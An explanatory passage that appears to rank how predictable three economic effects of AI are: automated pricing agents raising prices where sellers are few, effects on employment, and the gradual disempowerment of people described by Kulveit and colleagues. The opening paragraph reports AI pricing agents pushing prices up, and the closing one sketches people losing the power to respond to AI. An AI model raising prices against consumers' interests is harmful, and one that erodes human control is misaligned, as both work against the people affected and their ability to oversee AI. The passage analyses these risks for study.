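Economic theory, simulations and evidence from petrol stations all suggest that automated pricing raises prices when there are few sellers. The size of the increase is much less certain, because it changed with the wording of a prompt and the number of firms, and because firms will replace agents that earn less than their rivals' agents.

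Effects on employment are even harder to predict. Task measurements help identify exposed occupations, but the total effect depends on prices, new kinds of work, what students choose to study and how employers expect AI to develop. Economists disagree even about its direction. They also can't rerun a national economy to see how much of the result was chance, so frequent data by age and occupation are more useful here than a more precise forecast.

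Gradual disempowerment, as described by Kulveit and colleagues, comes last because nobody has observed the whole process. Their argument identifies conditions to watch, such as a government's dependence on taxes from wages, but it isn't enough to predict a date or estimate a reliable probability. Waiting for clear evidence is also most dangerous for this effect, because by then the people who would have to respond may have lost the power to do so.
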